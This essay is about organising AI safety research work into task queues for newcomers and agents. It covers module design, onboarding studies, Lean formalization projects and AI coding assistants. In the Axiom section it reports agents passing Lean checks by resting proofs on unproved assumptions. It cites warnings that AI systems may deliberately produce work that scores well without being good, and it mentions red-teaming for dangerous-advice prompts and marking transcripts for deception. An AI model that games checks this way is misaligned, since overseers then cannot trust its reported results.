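A team can use only as many newcomers as it has independent pieces of work. The standard way to create more of these pieces comes from computer scientist David Parnas's paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972).

### Modules and interfaces

Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first once, and sorts the results alphabetically. The obvious division has separate parts for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. But these parts all work directly on the stored text, so changing how the program stores it means changing every part.

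In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text. Other modules retrieve a character from it by giving the line, word and position. The requests it accepts are its interface. Someone writing the sorter needs to know only this interface, not how the text is stored, so the two modules can be written at the same time with few of the communication links that Brooks counted. Parnas advised starting with a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hiding each one in its own module.

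An Inspect evaluation already has boundaries of this kind. A newcomer can rewrite the questions in the dataset without reading the scorer, as long as each sample still has an input and a target. But the new questions can still affect the scoring. If the scorer looks for a phrase that the model had been copying from the question, rewording the question will lower the score even when the answers are just as good. Only someone who knows both parts is likely to foresee that. Choosing good boundaries therefore takes an expert, and reorganising tangled code around them is best done before a crisis.

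### What a queue entry contains

Each task in a queue needs a similar boundary. A good entry gives the goal and the reason for it, the inputs, the changes the newcomer may make, the acceptance test, the expected time and the reviewer. Like an interface, the list of allowed changes shows the newcomer what other people rely on. The acceptance test lets both sides agree on when the work is finished, and the newcomer can use the expected time to judge when to ask for help.

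Suppose the team of eight wants to know whether the score on its dangerous-advice evaluation survives rewording. A busy researcher might write this:

> Check whether the dangerous-advice eval is robust to rewording. Shouldn't take long. Ask Ana if anything is unclear.

The engineer has to ask Ana which version of the questions to use, how many to reword and how large a change would matter. An engineer who doesn't ask may reword ten questions, see a similar score and report that the evaluation is robust. A better entry answers these questions in advance:

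| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out whether the score moves by more than 5 percentage points when the same questions use different words. The release decision will cite this score. |
| Inputs | The trusted run in the registry, its saved settings and all 400 questions, version 3. Starter access is enough. |
| Allowed changes | The wording of the questions. Keep the model, the grader, the answer length and what each question asks for. |
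| Acceptance test | The original questions reproduce the trusted score to within 2 points. The reviewer reads 20 random rewordings, and at least 19 ask for the same thing as the original. The report gives both scores, the difference and its 95% confidence interval. |
| How to report the result | "Survives" if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, "does not survive" if the whole interval lies beyond 5 points, otherwise "unclear". |
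| Expected time | Two days. Ask for help after two hours without progress. |
| Reviewer | Ana, or Tom if she is away. Allow 30 minutes. |
| Check again | When the questions change, or after three months. |

The acceptance test doesn't depend on which result the engineer gets. If the team accepted only "survives", the engineer would have a reason to keep rewording until the score produced that result.

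The number of questions also matters. Suppose rewording changes the outcome on 10% of questions, equally often in each direction. With n questions, the confidence interval then extends about 1.96 × √(0.10/n) on either side of the measured difference, which is 3.1 percentage points for 400 questions and 6.2 for 100. An engineer who reworded only 100 questions could do faultless work and still be unable to show that the score survives rewording. A researcher can calculate this in a few minutes while writing the entry, but a newcomer may not know that it's necessary.

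### Which task should come first?

A queue also needs an order. Ju and colleagues interviewed 32 developers at Microsoft who had recently joined a new team, and 15 managers who had recently taken someone on. They found three strategies:

- Twelve managers and 14 developers described starting with simple tasks and making them gradually harder.
- Two managers and 12 developers described taking whatever had the highest priority.
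- One manager and six developers described starting with a loosely defined task, such as a prototype.

Starting with simple tasks gave newcomers early successes, which built their confidence, but it is slow. One manager's plan began with a week of easy bugs or settings, followed by two or three weeks of small bugs and features, and then three to nine months becoming expert in one area. An eight-week crisis would end early in that last stage.

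Teams under pressure tended to give newcomers tasks in priority order, and four of the six developers in such teams had started this way. Newcomers produce something useful at once, but of all 12 developers who started this way, eight called their tasks challenging, and one said she had no confidence at all when she received an urgent task. Another enjoyed it because his colleagues were all concentrating on the same problem and he felt safe asking for help. Both managers who used this strategy had newcomers work alongside an experienced developer at first, which takes up mentors' time.

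Loosely defined tasks suited some senior developers and new teams, but two developers who had started with such a task had still not delivered it when the researchers spoke to them. In a follow-up survey answered by only 37 of 754 managers, 86% said they started junior developers with simple tasks, and 49% said the same of senior developers. The study recorded people's experiences and did not measure their output.

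For ten experienced engineers on loan, a reasonable compromise is to start each with one short task with a known answer, such as the rerun in the sample playbook, and then assign the most urgent entry that person can do without a researcher beside them. Whatever order the tasks come in, the manager should explain how each one fits into the team's work before the engineer starts it. Fourteen of the developers found this explanation helpful, and one who never got it had trouble asking for help.

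Open-source projects have tried task queues on a much larger scale. Many put the label "good first issue" on tasks they consider suitable for newcomers. *A First Look at Good First Issues on GitHub* (Tan, Zhou and Sun, 2020) analysed 9,368 of these tasks from 816 popular projects. Newcomers solved only a little over half of them, and the labelled tasks usually took longer to solve than ordinary ones. Some were unsuitable for beginners, and insiders often find suitability hard to judge.

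*Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked at 48,402 such tasks and found that experts joined the discussion of about 70%, usually with one expert making two comments. Newcomers were more likely to finish when an expert was involved, but less likely to keep contributing to the project afterwards, perhaps because those who needed help were less committed or less skilled to begin with. For a team that borrows people for eight weeks, the finding on completion matters more, and it suggests that even a labelled task needs somebody available to answer a question or two.

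### Fifty volunteers and a proof checker

The need to review newcomers' work limits how many a team can use. Mathematicians can automate much of this reviewing by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 volunteers studied 4,694 simple laws about an operation that combines two things into one, such as the law that the order of the two doesn't matter. For every pair of laws, they wanted to know whether the first implies the second, which made 22,028,942 questions. They started in September 2024 and had answered them all by April 2025.

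The questions were easy to divide among contributors because each could be settled without knowing how the others had been. Their difficulty varied enormously. A computer search found 524 small multiplication tables that together answered about 62% of the questions, while the hardest single question took several people several months and about 4,000 lines of Lean. Nobody could have reliably estimated in advance how long that question would take.

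Organisers posted tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and volunteers claimed them by leaving a comment. A script let only one person hold a task at a time, and volunteers could give a task back. When a volunteer submitted a proof, the system checked it automatically, and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it to the project. In an earlier project, the mathematician Terence Tao had tracked by hand which volunteer held each task. Automating this gave the organisers more time to help contributors and review their work.

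An ordinary mathematical collaboration has fewer than ten members, who check each other's arguments and often know one another. Mutual checking doesn't work for 50 strangers with different training. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each logical step, so nobody has to trust a contributor or follow every line of their argument. But the kernel only checks whether a proof establishes the statement as written. Maintainers still had to make sure that the definitions were right and that the statement meant what the mathematicians intended.

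The maintainers also had to look after the software around Lean, which Lean's kernel does not check. Contributors proved about 600,000 results in Lean, and ordinary programs derived the rest. Bolan and colleagues warn that one indexing mistake in such a program could produce many false conjectures and lead contributors to work on them. They compare the maintainers' role to that of senior researchers in a large experiment, and advise appointing enough maintainers before a project begins. Because their own team was small at the start, some poor design choices got through, including a theory that duplicated part of Lean's standard library. By the time they noticed, replacing it was no longer worth the effort.

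### Dozens of agents and 380 tasks

The same method has since worked with AI agents in place of most of the people. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company translated the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, into Lean. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

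*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how Axiom divided a large mathematics project among agents and people. Axiom first drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and agents began claiming tasks on GitHub the next day. Some agents broke theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

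The agents soon began proving the wrong things. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough and then proving the rest. Lean accepted these proofs because each followed from its assumptions. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on unproved assumptions. In terms of the queue entry above, the agents passed the acceptance test by making a change that should not have been allowed.

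On 13 October, after almost two weeks, the agents were still writing a lot of code but completed only one milestone task. The remaining tasks were too large, and nobody could tell how much of each was left. Axiom divided them into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the result it needed. A human team could do the same, recording with each task the larger question that its result will help to answer.

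Anthropic had a related problem when its agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to a platform that kept a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies, so that agents could choose what to prove next. A theorem's statement works like one of Parnas's interfaces because an agent can use it without knowing how another agent will prove it.

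Neither project removed the need for experts. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors. When an agent found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper, Axiom consulted two group theory specialists, and an idea that one of them had published in 1976 led to a way around the problem. Nobody could have planned that task on the first day. Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) think such surprises make it hard to divide the work centrally in advance, and propose letting agents compete for bounties instead. A small safety team has less need for a market, but it should expect to rewrite its task queue every few days.

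### Where safety research has no checker

Safety research has nothing as reliable as Lean's kernel, although some of its tasks come fairly close. The table gives four examples.

| Task | How to check the result | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find a prompt that makes the model give dangerous advice | Run the prompt again | Advice that sounds dangerous but wouldn't work |
| Make an evaluation run on a new model | Reproduce a trusted score on an old model | A fault that affects only the new model |
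| Mark 200 transcripts for signs of deception | Have two people mark each one separately | A misunderstanding that both people share |
| Explain why the model behaves strangely | Use the explanation to predict a new experiment | A wrong explanation that happens to predict correctly |

The search for dangerous prompts resembles the search for multiplication tables in the Equational Theories Project. Finding one may take days, but anyone can test it in minutes, however it was found. The team can therefore give the search to people whose judgement it has no reason to trust yet. If they find nothing, the team learns much less, because they may only have searched badly. Lean can check a proof that no counterexample exists, but nobody can give a comparable proof that a model has no dangerous prompts.

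For work like marking transcripts, a team can save experts' time by having two newcomers mark the same transcripts separately. If two engineers each mark the same 200 transcripts and disagree on 15% of them, a researcher has to read those 30. The researcher should also read perhaps 20 on which the engineers agreed, in case both misunderstood the instructions in the same way. The researcher then reads 50 transcripts instead of 200, but the marking takes twice as much of the engineers' time as it would if only one of them marked each transcript.

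Explaining a strange behaviour is different, because the researchers may not know what a correct answer would look like until they see one. They can still give out pieces of the work, such as running a particular comparison, but they have to decide which comparisons to run and what the results mean together.

### Writing the questions in advance

Much of the judgement in a task goes into choosing and describing it, and researchers can do some of that before a crisis. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposes this in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, though he has AI systems in mind rather than borrowed engineers. He expects researchers to spend their time defining projects and judging results as AI systems take over carrying out the research. He therefore suggests writing up many well-scoped experiments in advance, and in some fields spending a meaningful share of research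 time on this instead of on running experiments.

Hobbhahn also wants researchers to prepare metrics for judging the results. Researchers may have to choose among thousands of proposals with little time to understand each one, and an AI system might deliberately produce work that scores well without being good. Human helpers seldom intend to do this, but a newcomer under pressure can also focus on passing the acceptance test and lose sight of the goal. Hobbhahn expects prewritten projects to work best for research that many people or systems can do in parallel, and less well when each experiment depends on the one before.

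In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) believes that writing good questions is the scarce part of research. He separates carrying out specified work from turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model pretending to share its developers' goals) so exactly that an evaluation would be sure to test the right thing. Three of the five research agendas he considers say explicitly that the right questions have not been found yet. An AI system can suggest 20 definitions, but he thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the concern, and in March 2026 he expected this to hold for at least 18 months.

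If that is right, a queue can run empty no matter how many engineers arrive. The engineers would mainly carry out specified work, and Africa expected AI to do almost all of it within 6 to 12 months. He recommends that funders stop paying people to do it. A team might then gain more from borrowing two researchers who can write good queue entries than from borrowing ten engineers to complete them.

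Africa's case rests mostly on conversations and his own judgement, and he calls the quantitative evidence on framing questions thin. Axiom's project offers some evidence against it, since its agents helped formulate a new theorem to replace the faulty step. But the agents had a fixed goal, and Lean could check immediately whether a proof was valid. Africa says that better ways of checking claims about alignment could make framing questions much easier to automate.

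Hobbhahn and Africa disagree less than it may seem, because if good questions are scarce, researchers have more reason to write them down when they have time to think. But a crisis like the one in the example begins with behaviour that nobody can explain, so the most important questions can't be in the queue yet. Entries written in advance can cover the tests that a team would want in almost any crisis, such as checking whether rewording changes the scores, whether the grader's judgements match people's and whether an older model behaves the same way. If others run these tests, the researchers have more time to frame the new questions.

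### What a queue costs to keep

With a 6-week ramp-up, the ten engineers in the earlier model produce about 50 weeks of work during the crisis, or 125 two-day tasks. At an hour per entry, writing all of them in advance would take one researcher about three weeks. A stock of 20 is more realistic. It gives each engineer two tasks, and while they work on those, the researchers can write more based on what the crisis requires.

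Entries also go stale. A colleague may already have done the task, the questions may have changed, or the result may no longer matter. If a tenth of the remaining entries became useless every month, about 53% would still be good after six months, leaving 10 or 11 usable entries out of 20. A stale entry can waste two days of an engineer's time, but a researcher can usually spot one in a minute or two. It is therefore worth spending half an hour each month reading through the whole queue.

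Reviews can hold up everyone at once. At full speed, ten engineers with two-day tasks finish five a day. Suppose finished tasks arrive at random and reviews vary in length, averaging half an hour. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from handing in a task to getting it back as 1/(c - a) days, where c is the number of reviews the team can do per day and a is the number of tasks that arrive per day. With three hours a day for reviews, the team can do six, and an engineer waits a day on average for the result. With four hours it can do eight, and the average wait falls to a third of a day. With two and a half hours or less, the backlog keeps growing. Ju and colleagues interviewed a developer who could not get timely reviews from other teams, and they observed that such waiting hurts newcomers' motivation and confidence. Engineers can start another task while they wait,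 but by the time they return to the first one, they have begun to forget it.

Finally, somebody has to fit the finished pieces together, and even correct work can be hard to use. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was translating a sphere-packing proof into Lean when an AI company, Math, Inc., produced its own version. The team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and redid the work, still with a good deal of help from AI.

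Integration also slowed Axiom's agents. A change to one basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that depended on it, until engineers let agents share results that Lean had already confirmed. In a safety team, ten engineers might hand in correct results with different file formats and different names for the same model, and a researcher would then spend days making them comparable. The entry can prevent much of this by specifying the format of the result and who will use it. That person should try to use the first engineer's result before the other nine finish.

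## Can an AI assistant answer newcomers' questions?

Even a good queue entry leaves some questions unanswered, and ten engineers can easily ask more questions than eight busy researchers have time to answer. An AI assistant that newcomers consult while doing the work themselves could answer many of these at any hour. It saves mentors time only if its answers are right or newcomers can tell which ones are wrong.

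### How an assistant finds an answer

A codebase is usually too long for a language model to read in full for every question, so the assistant has to find the relevant parts first. One method, retrieval-augmented generation, splits the code and documents into passages in advance, then gives the model the passages closest in meaning to each question. Research cited in *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) found that models can explain code and answer questions about a repository when retrieval gives them enough context. Many assistants can also search step by step and run commands.

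Suppose an engineer is about to run the dangerous-advice evaluation on a new model and asks which model grades the answers. The assistant might work like this:

1. It searches the code for "scorer" and finds the line in the team's file that sets up the grading.
2. It reads that line and sees that it names no grader.
3. It opens Inspect's own code to find the default, which is the model under test.
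4. It runs the evaluation on one question and reads the log, which confirms that the new model graded its own answer.
5. It answers the engineer and gives the file and line number behind each step.

The search may still find an outdated copy of the file, or the model may cite a real line that doesn't support its claim. Running the code catches some of these errors. The assistant should have only the permissions of the person asking, so that newcomers can't use it to learn about restricted results.

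### Questions the code can't answer

The engineer may then ask whether the researchers meant the model to grade itself. The code looks the same either way. If nobody recorded the decision, the assistant may offer a plausible reason, and the engineer may not realise it is a guess.

| Question | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| What does this function return? | The code |
| Which model graded last month's run? | The run's log |
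| Why did the team choose these 400 questions? | A record of the decision |
| Has anyone tried a different grader? | A log of failed experiments |
| Which of these three scores does the team trust? | A run registry that somebody keeps up to date |
| Is a six-point drop worth delaying the release? | A researcher has to judge |

Interviews with newcomers show a similar division. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. In 12 of the 13 accounts, AI had replaced senior colleagues for questions about how to implement something, which syntax to use or which library to choose. Senior colleagues still got questions about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. One developer used to ask how to implement something and now asks whether the result follows the company's rules. Another said that AI fails when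 a system spans several repositories, because it doesn't have the full context. Bastos and Ribeiro recruited most of the interviewees through a personal network, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Anthropic (2025) reports the same shift among its own staff. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Of those surveyed, 42% used its model, Claude, every day to understand code, and staff now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One person said that junior staff came to them with questions less often. Another still did some tasks without Claude, because explaining what they knew about their team's code would have taken longer than doing the work.

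Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes a team whose rule is to ask Claude before looking for the person who made a change. Its engineers still want human experts to review security-sensitive code. The team also plans less in design documents and more in prototypes and in discussions attached to code changes. An assistant can search those written discussions, so it has more information to draw on than when a team debates in meetings.

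Mentors would save time if newcomers asked them fewer questions, although neither company's account includes a count of mentor hours. But questions also help mentors notice when a researcher is lost. The new graduates at Microsoft already hid their difficulties, and an assistant makes hiding them easier.

### What people learn when they ask an assistant

A correct answer can still teach a newcomer little. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used, without AI help.

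The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. A gap this large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on questions about finding errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

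The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished, so the two-minute figure probably understates the benefit. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because several people in the other group got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study to prevent this. An assistant may therefore save more time for an engineer who is also new to the programming language.

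Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
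| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers who had no AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. These results don't show that newcomers only need to ask for explanations, because Shen and Tamkin randomised access to the assistant but let people choose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

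A second experiment with programmers supports the same conclusion. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computing students three short exercises in C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises, and those with ordinary web search scored 69%. Two days later, the ChatGPT group could answer 39% of questions about the work, and the web search group 52%. Some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which someone who had pasted in the code had little reason to remember, but a safety team would want its engineers to know those details.

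An experiment on learning facts and concepts found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). They also wrote better essays in that second session, without AI.

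The first of these gains is probably too high. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller figure is more trustworthy.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, whereas Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct answers. The subject may also matter, because someone who reads a clear explanation of gene editing learns about the topic, but a programmer who receives working code never sees the errors they would have learned from about how the library behaves. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so this is a guess. If it is right, an engineer in a crisis is closer to Shen and Tamkin's developers, since the work is programming and everyone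 wants it done quickly.

Both studies found better results among people who used AI to explain things. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who mostly had AI write for them handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage a week later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, finds this pattern across many experiments and notes that none of them randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves. Some randomised what the assistant offered, which is the part a team can control.

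### Ten developers in an unfamiliar system

A short exercise with a new library leaves out much of the difficulty of a real codebase. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, used a task closer to a newcomer's first, asking ten advanced students with an average of two and a half years in industry to repair user registration in a web application of about 35,000 lines. The repair required changes to five files, and each session lasted up to three hours. Five participants could use both ChatGPT and the web, while the other five could use only the web.

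Three of the five participants with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Even if the assistant made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of the four successes in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. The sessions ran between February and May 2025 with GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Participants also had to paste in code themselves, and an assistant that searches the repository would probably do better.

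Anderson and colleagues rated each participant's understanding of the system from their answers and a sketch of its parts. The groups with and without ChatGPT had the same spread of ratings: one high, three medium and one low. Among the people rated medium, two of the three with ChatGPT succeeded, and none of the three without it did. With so few people this may be luck, but it fits the idea that an assistant can help someone finish a change without understanding the system any better. The fastest person to succeed did not have ChatGPT. They traced how the application worked before changing anything and finished in 29 minutes.

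The recordings also show how an assistant can mislead. One participant pasted in a piece of code, and ChatGPT misidentified the part of the system it came from. The participant followed the advice and later spent an hour looking for the resulting fault. Asking again didn't help, because each new question rested on the same mistake. Another participant described the system wrongly in their questions, and ChatGPT based its answers on that description.

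In other cases the mistake was the person's. One participant misread correct advice from ChatGPT and changed the wrong function. ChatGPT kept to its original answer through several further questions until the participant understood it. A colleague might have lost patience, but might also have looked at the screen and seen the mistake at once.

### Does onboarding get faster?

Companies report large gains, but most of the figures come from firms that sell AI tools or ways of measuring developers' work. DX, which sells software for measuring developer productivity, compared new hires at six multinational companies in *AI cuts developer onboarding time in half*. Those who used AI every day reached their tenth accepted code change in 49 days, compared with 91 days for those who didn't use it. The people who chose to use AI daily may also have been more experienced or had easier projects.

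A later analysis, *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (Reock, 2026), covers more companies but has no comparison group. DX's average ramp-up time for daily AI users at 400 companies was 33 days, down from 39 a few months earlier. Reock acknowledges that the measure doesn't show the quality of the changes, how much rework they cause or how well new hires understand the system. A ramp-up of 33 days would still take more than half of an eight-week loan.

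Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, reports that newcomers made their first code change in 65% less time. Houck and colleagues credit an onboarding assistant called FirstMate, which sets up the newcomer's computer, finds documents and introduces the code. The reduction is more than twice that from giving newcomers a trivial first task at another Microsoft organisation. The paper doesn't describe how Microsoft made the comparison or how much of the gain came from automatic set-up, which needs no conversation. At Anthropic, the manager of the team that asks Claude first says that new engineers contribute real code within their first week, much sooner than a year earlier, but doesn't say how long it took then.

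None of these accounts describes a randomised comparison. They make it plausible that assistants help newcomers make a first contribution sooner, since much of that delay comes from tools and documents. They are weak evidence that newcomers become fully productive sooner, and they don't measure whether newcomers can judge their own results.

### When quick output is enough

How much an engineer needs to understand depends on who or what will catch a mistake. Suppose one of the ten spends two weeks converting old evaluations to the team's current format. If each converted evaluation reproduces a trusted score, the team can use it even if the assistant wrote most of the code and the engineer has forgotten the details a month later. An agent might be able to do the whole conversion.

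Another engineer has to decide whether a drop in a model's dangerous answers is real or due to a faulty grader. Saved scores alone can't show which, so the engineer needs to know how the evaluation could go wrong. Engineers learn this by fixing errors, and they lose that practice if the assistant fixes every error for them. One of the developers in Brazil used AI to implement a rule in a financial system that the developer didn't understand. The client noticed the mistake and the team had to undo the work, but a safety team may have no client to notice such mistakes.

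Shen and Tamkin's figures give a rough idea of how much extra time understanding takes. Developers who asked only about concepts took 13% longer than those who had the assistant write everything. If that difference applied to all their work, an engineer would lose almost a week of an eight-week loan. That adds up to about nine weeks for ten engineers, but less than two weeks for two. It therefore makes sense to ask for full understanding only from the few who will judge results. The loss is probably larger now, because current assistants write working code much faster than GPT-4o did, while people read explanations no faster.

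The team has to choose those few early. Engineers who can find and explain the planted fault in the sample playbook are good candidates. They should do that exercise without the assistant, because otherwise the result may reflect the assistant's ability more than their own.

### A set-up that protects understanding

For engineers who will judge results, the team can give the assistant standing instructions such as these:

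> Explain how the relevant code works before you suggest a change. Give the file and line for every claim about our code, and label your inferences as guesses. For questions about why we chose something or whether we trust a result, quote the decision record or the run registry. If neither has the answer, say so and name the researcher on duty.

The rule about explaining first has the best evidence. Fan describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had no AI. A second group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and their exam scores did not detectably fall. Their practice scores also rose more than those of the ordinary GPT-4 group. School mathematics is quite different from evaluating AI models, but the second version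 differed only in the instructions and safeguards around the model, so a team could make a similar change with little effort.

But hints can be too vague. In another trial that Fan reviews, with 329 students, novices given only reflective questions often did nothing with them. Combining the questions with specific directions led to more revisions. An assistant for newcomers should therefore say which file to open and what to look for, then let the engineer work out the consequence. Some products already have similar settings. Anthropic mentions Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and a Study Mode in ChatGPT, but its summary gives no results for them.

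None of the experiments above tested whether line-by-line citations improve learning. The argument for them is that they make an answer quick to check. Most of the developers whom Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed used AI mainly where they could check its answers, and citations could let them check answers about code they don't know yet. Citations help only if the engineer opens them, so a reviewer might ask the engineer to show one or two of the cited lines behind a result.

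A short quiz can show whether the engineer has understood. Before someone judges results from the dangerous-advice evaluation, they could answer three questions without the assistant:

- If you change only the model's name, which model grades the answers?
- What could lower the score without any change in the model's behaviour?
- Which earlier run should this setup reproduce, and how closely?

A researcher can read each engineer's answers in five minutes, or all ten engineers' answers in under an hour. Both Fan and Bergh and Vassar point out that, in memory experiments, people retain more when they have to recall something than when a task goes smoothly. In the nearest test with AI, a trial with 968 people, participants practised a skill themselves while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved a great deal, but the skill was empathic communication. Kara and colleagues put quizzes into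 their code tours but did not test what the quizzes added.

Giving engineers a way to reach a human is also untested, but the participant who lost an hour to ChatGPT's mistake shows why it matters. The team could tell engineers to call a researcher after half an hour without progress, or whenever the assistant can't cite a source for an answer that affects a result. Some engineers won't call, and others won't know that they need to. Kara and colleagues note that such assistants respond only when someone asks, and a newcomer may not know what to ask. A researcher can add two or three starting questions to each queue entry, and should still check on every engineer once a day. The assistant's logs would make those visits shorter, provided the engineers know that the team reads them. For example, the researcher could first visit an engineer who has asked six questions about the same error in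 an afternoon.

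## Does the same preparation help AI agents?

The extra workers in a crisis may be AI agents, which carry out whole tasks such as changing code and running the tests. By late 2026, agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) already described AI as an increasingly integral part of research there. In July, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Researchers disagree about how much faster the companies now work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions one large claim and calls better measurement "hard but doable".

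The team of eight could therefore start fifty agents on the first morning of the crisis, whether or not any engineers arrive. But an agent usually begins each task knowing only what it can read, so it has to ramp up a little every time, while a borrowed engineer does so only once. Most of the experiments so far don't support the idea that written preparation is even more valuable for agents than for people, although this repeated ramp-up would seem to make it so.

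### Context files

A context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describes a code repository to agents, including which commands to run and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and the companies that make agents recommend them. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a post for AI safety researchers, similarly advises putting effort into documentation so that AI tools have plenty of context.

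*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether context files work. Four agents were given 138 bugs and feature requests from 12 little-known Python projects. Each agent tried every task with no context file, with one generated by an AI model, and with the one written by the project's developers. A task counted as solved if the new code passed all the tests.

| Agent and model | Solved with no file | Solved with generated file | Solved with developers' file | Cost with no file | Cost with generated file | Cost with developers' file |
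|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Either difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.37), but the gap of about 4 points between the two kinds of file is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). Both kinds raised the cost per task by about a fifth. On another 300 tasks, from well-known projects, generated files again barely changed the success rate and raised costs by 20%.

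The agents did follow the files. They used an installation tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. Most of the files described the project's layout, but these descriptions did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, however, generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average among the three agents they retested, and did better than the developers' files. An overview seems to help when the agent has nothing else to read, as in many research codebases.

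*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared ways of giving agents the information. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex attempted 17, drawn from three Python projects. They tried each task three times with no context file, three times with the full file in their instructions, and three times with a set of documents on separate topics to consult when needed. For one project, the set contained the same text as the context file, but for the other two it was roughly 10 and 18 times as long. In the 288 valid runs, Claude Code succeeded 53% of the time without a file and 56% with either form of help. Codex succeeded 59% of the time without a file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the documents to consult.

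This experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement, and that reliably detecting a 10-point one would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined failures in which the code passed all but a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not facts about the repository. In one case, the software needed to renew its login credentials in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri attributes this to poor design, but the task description could also have been incomplete, since both designs are reasonable until someone specifies which one the project needs.

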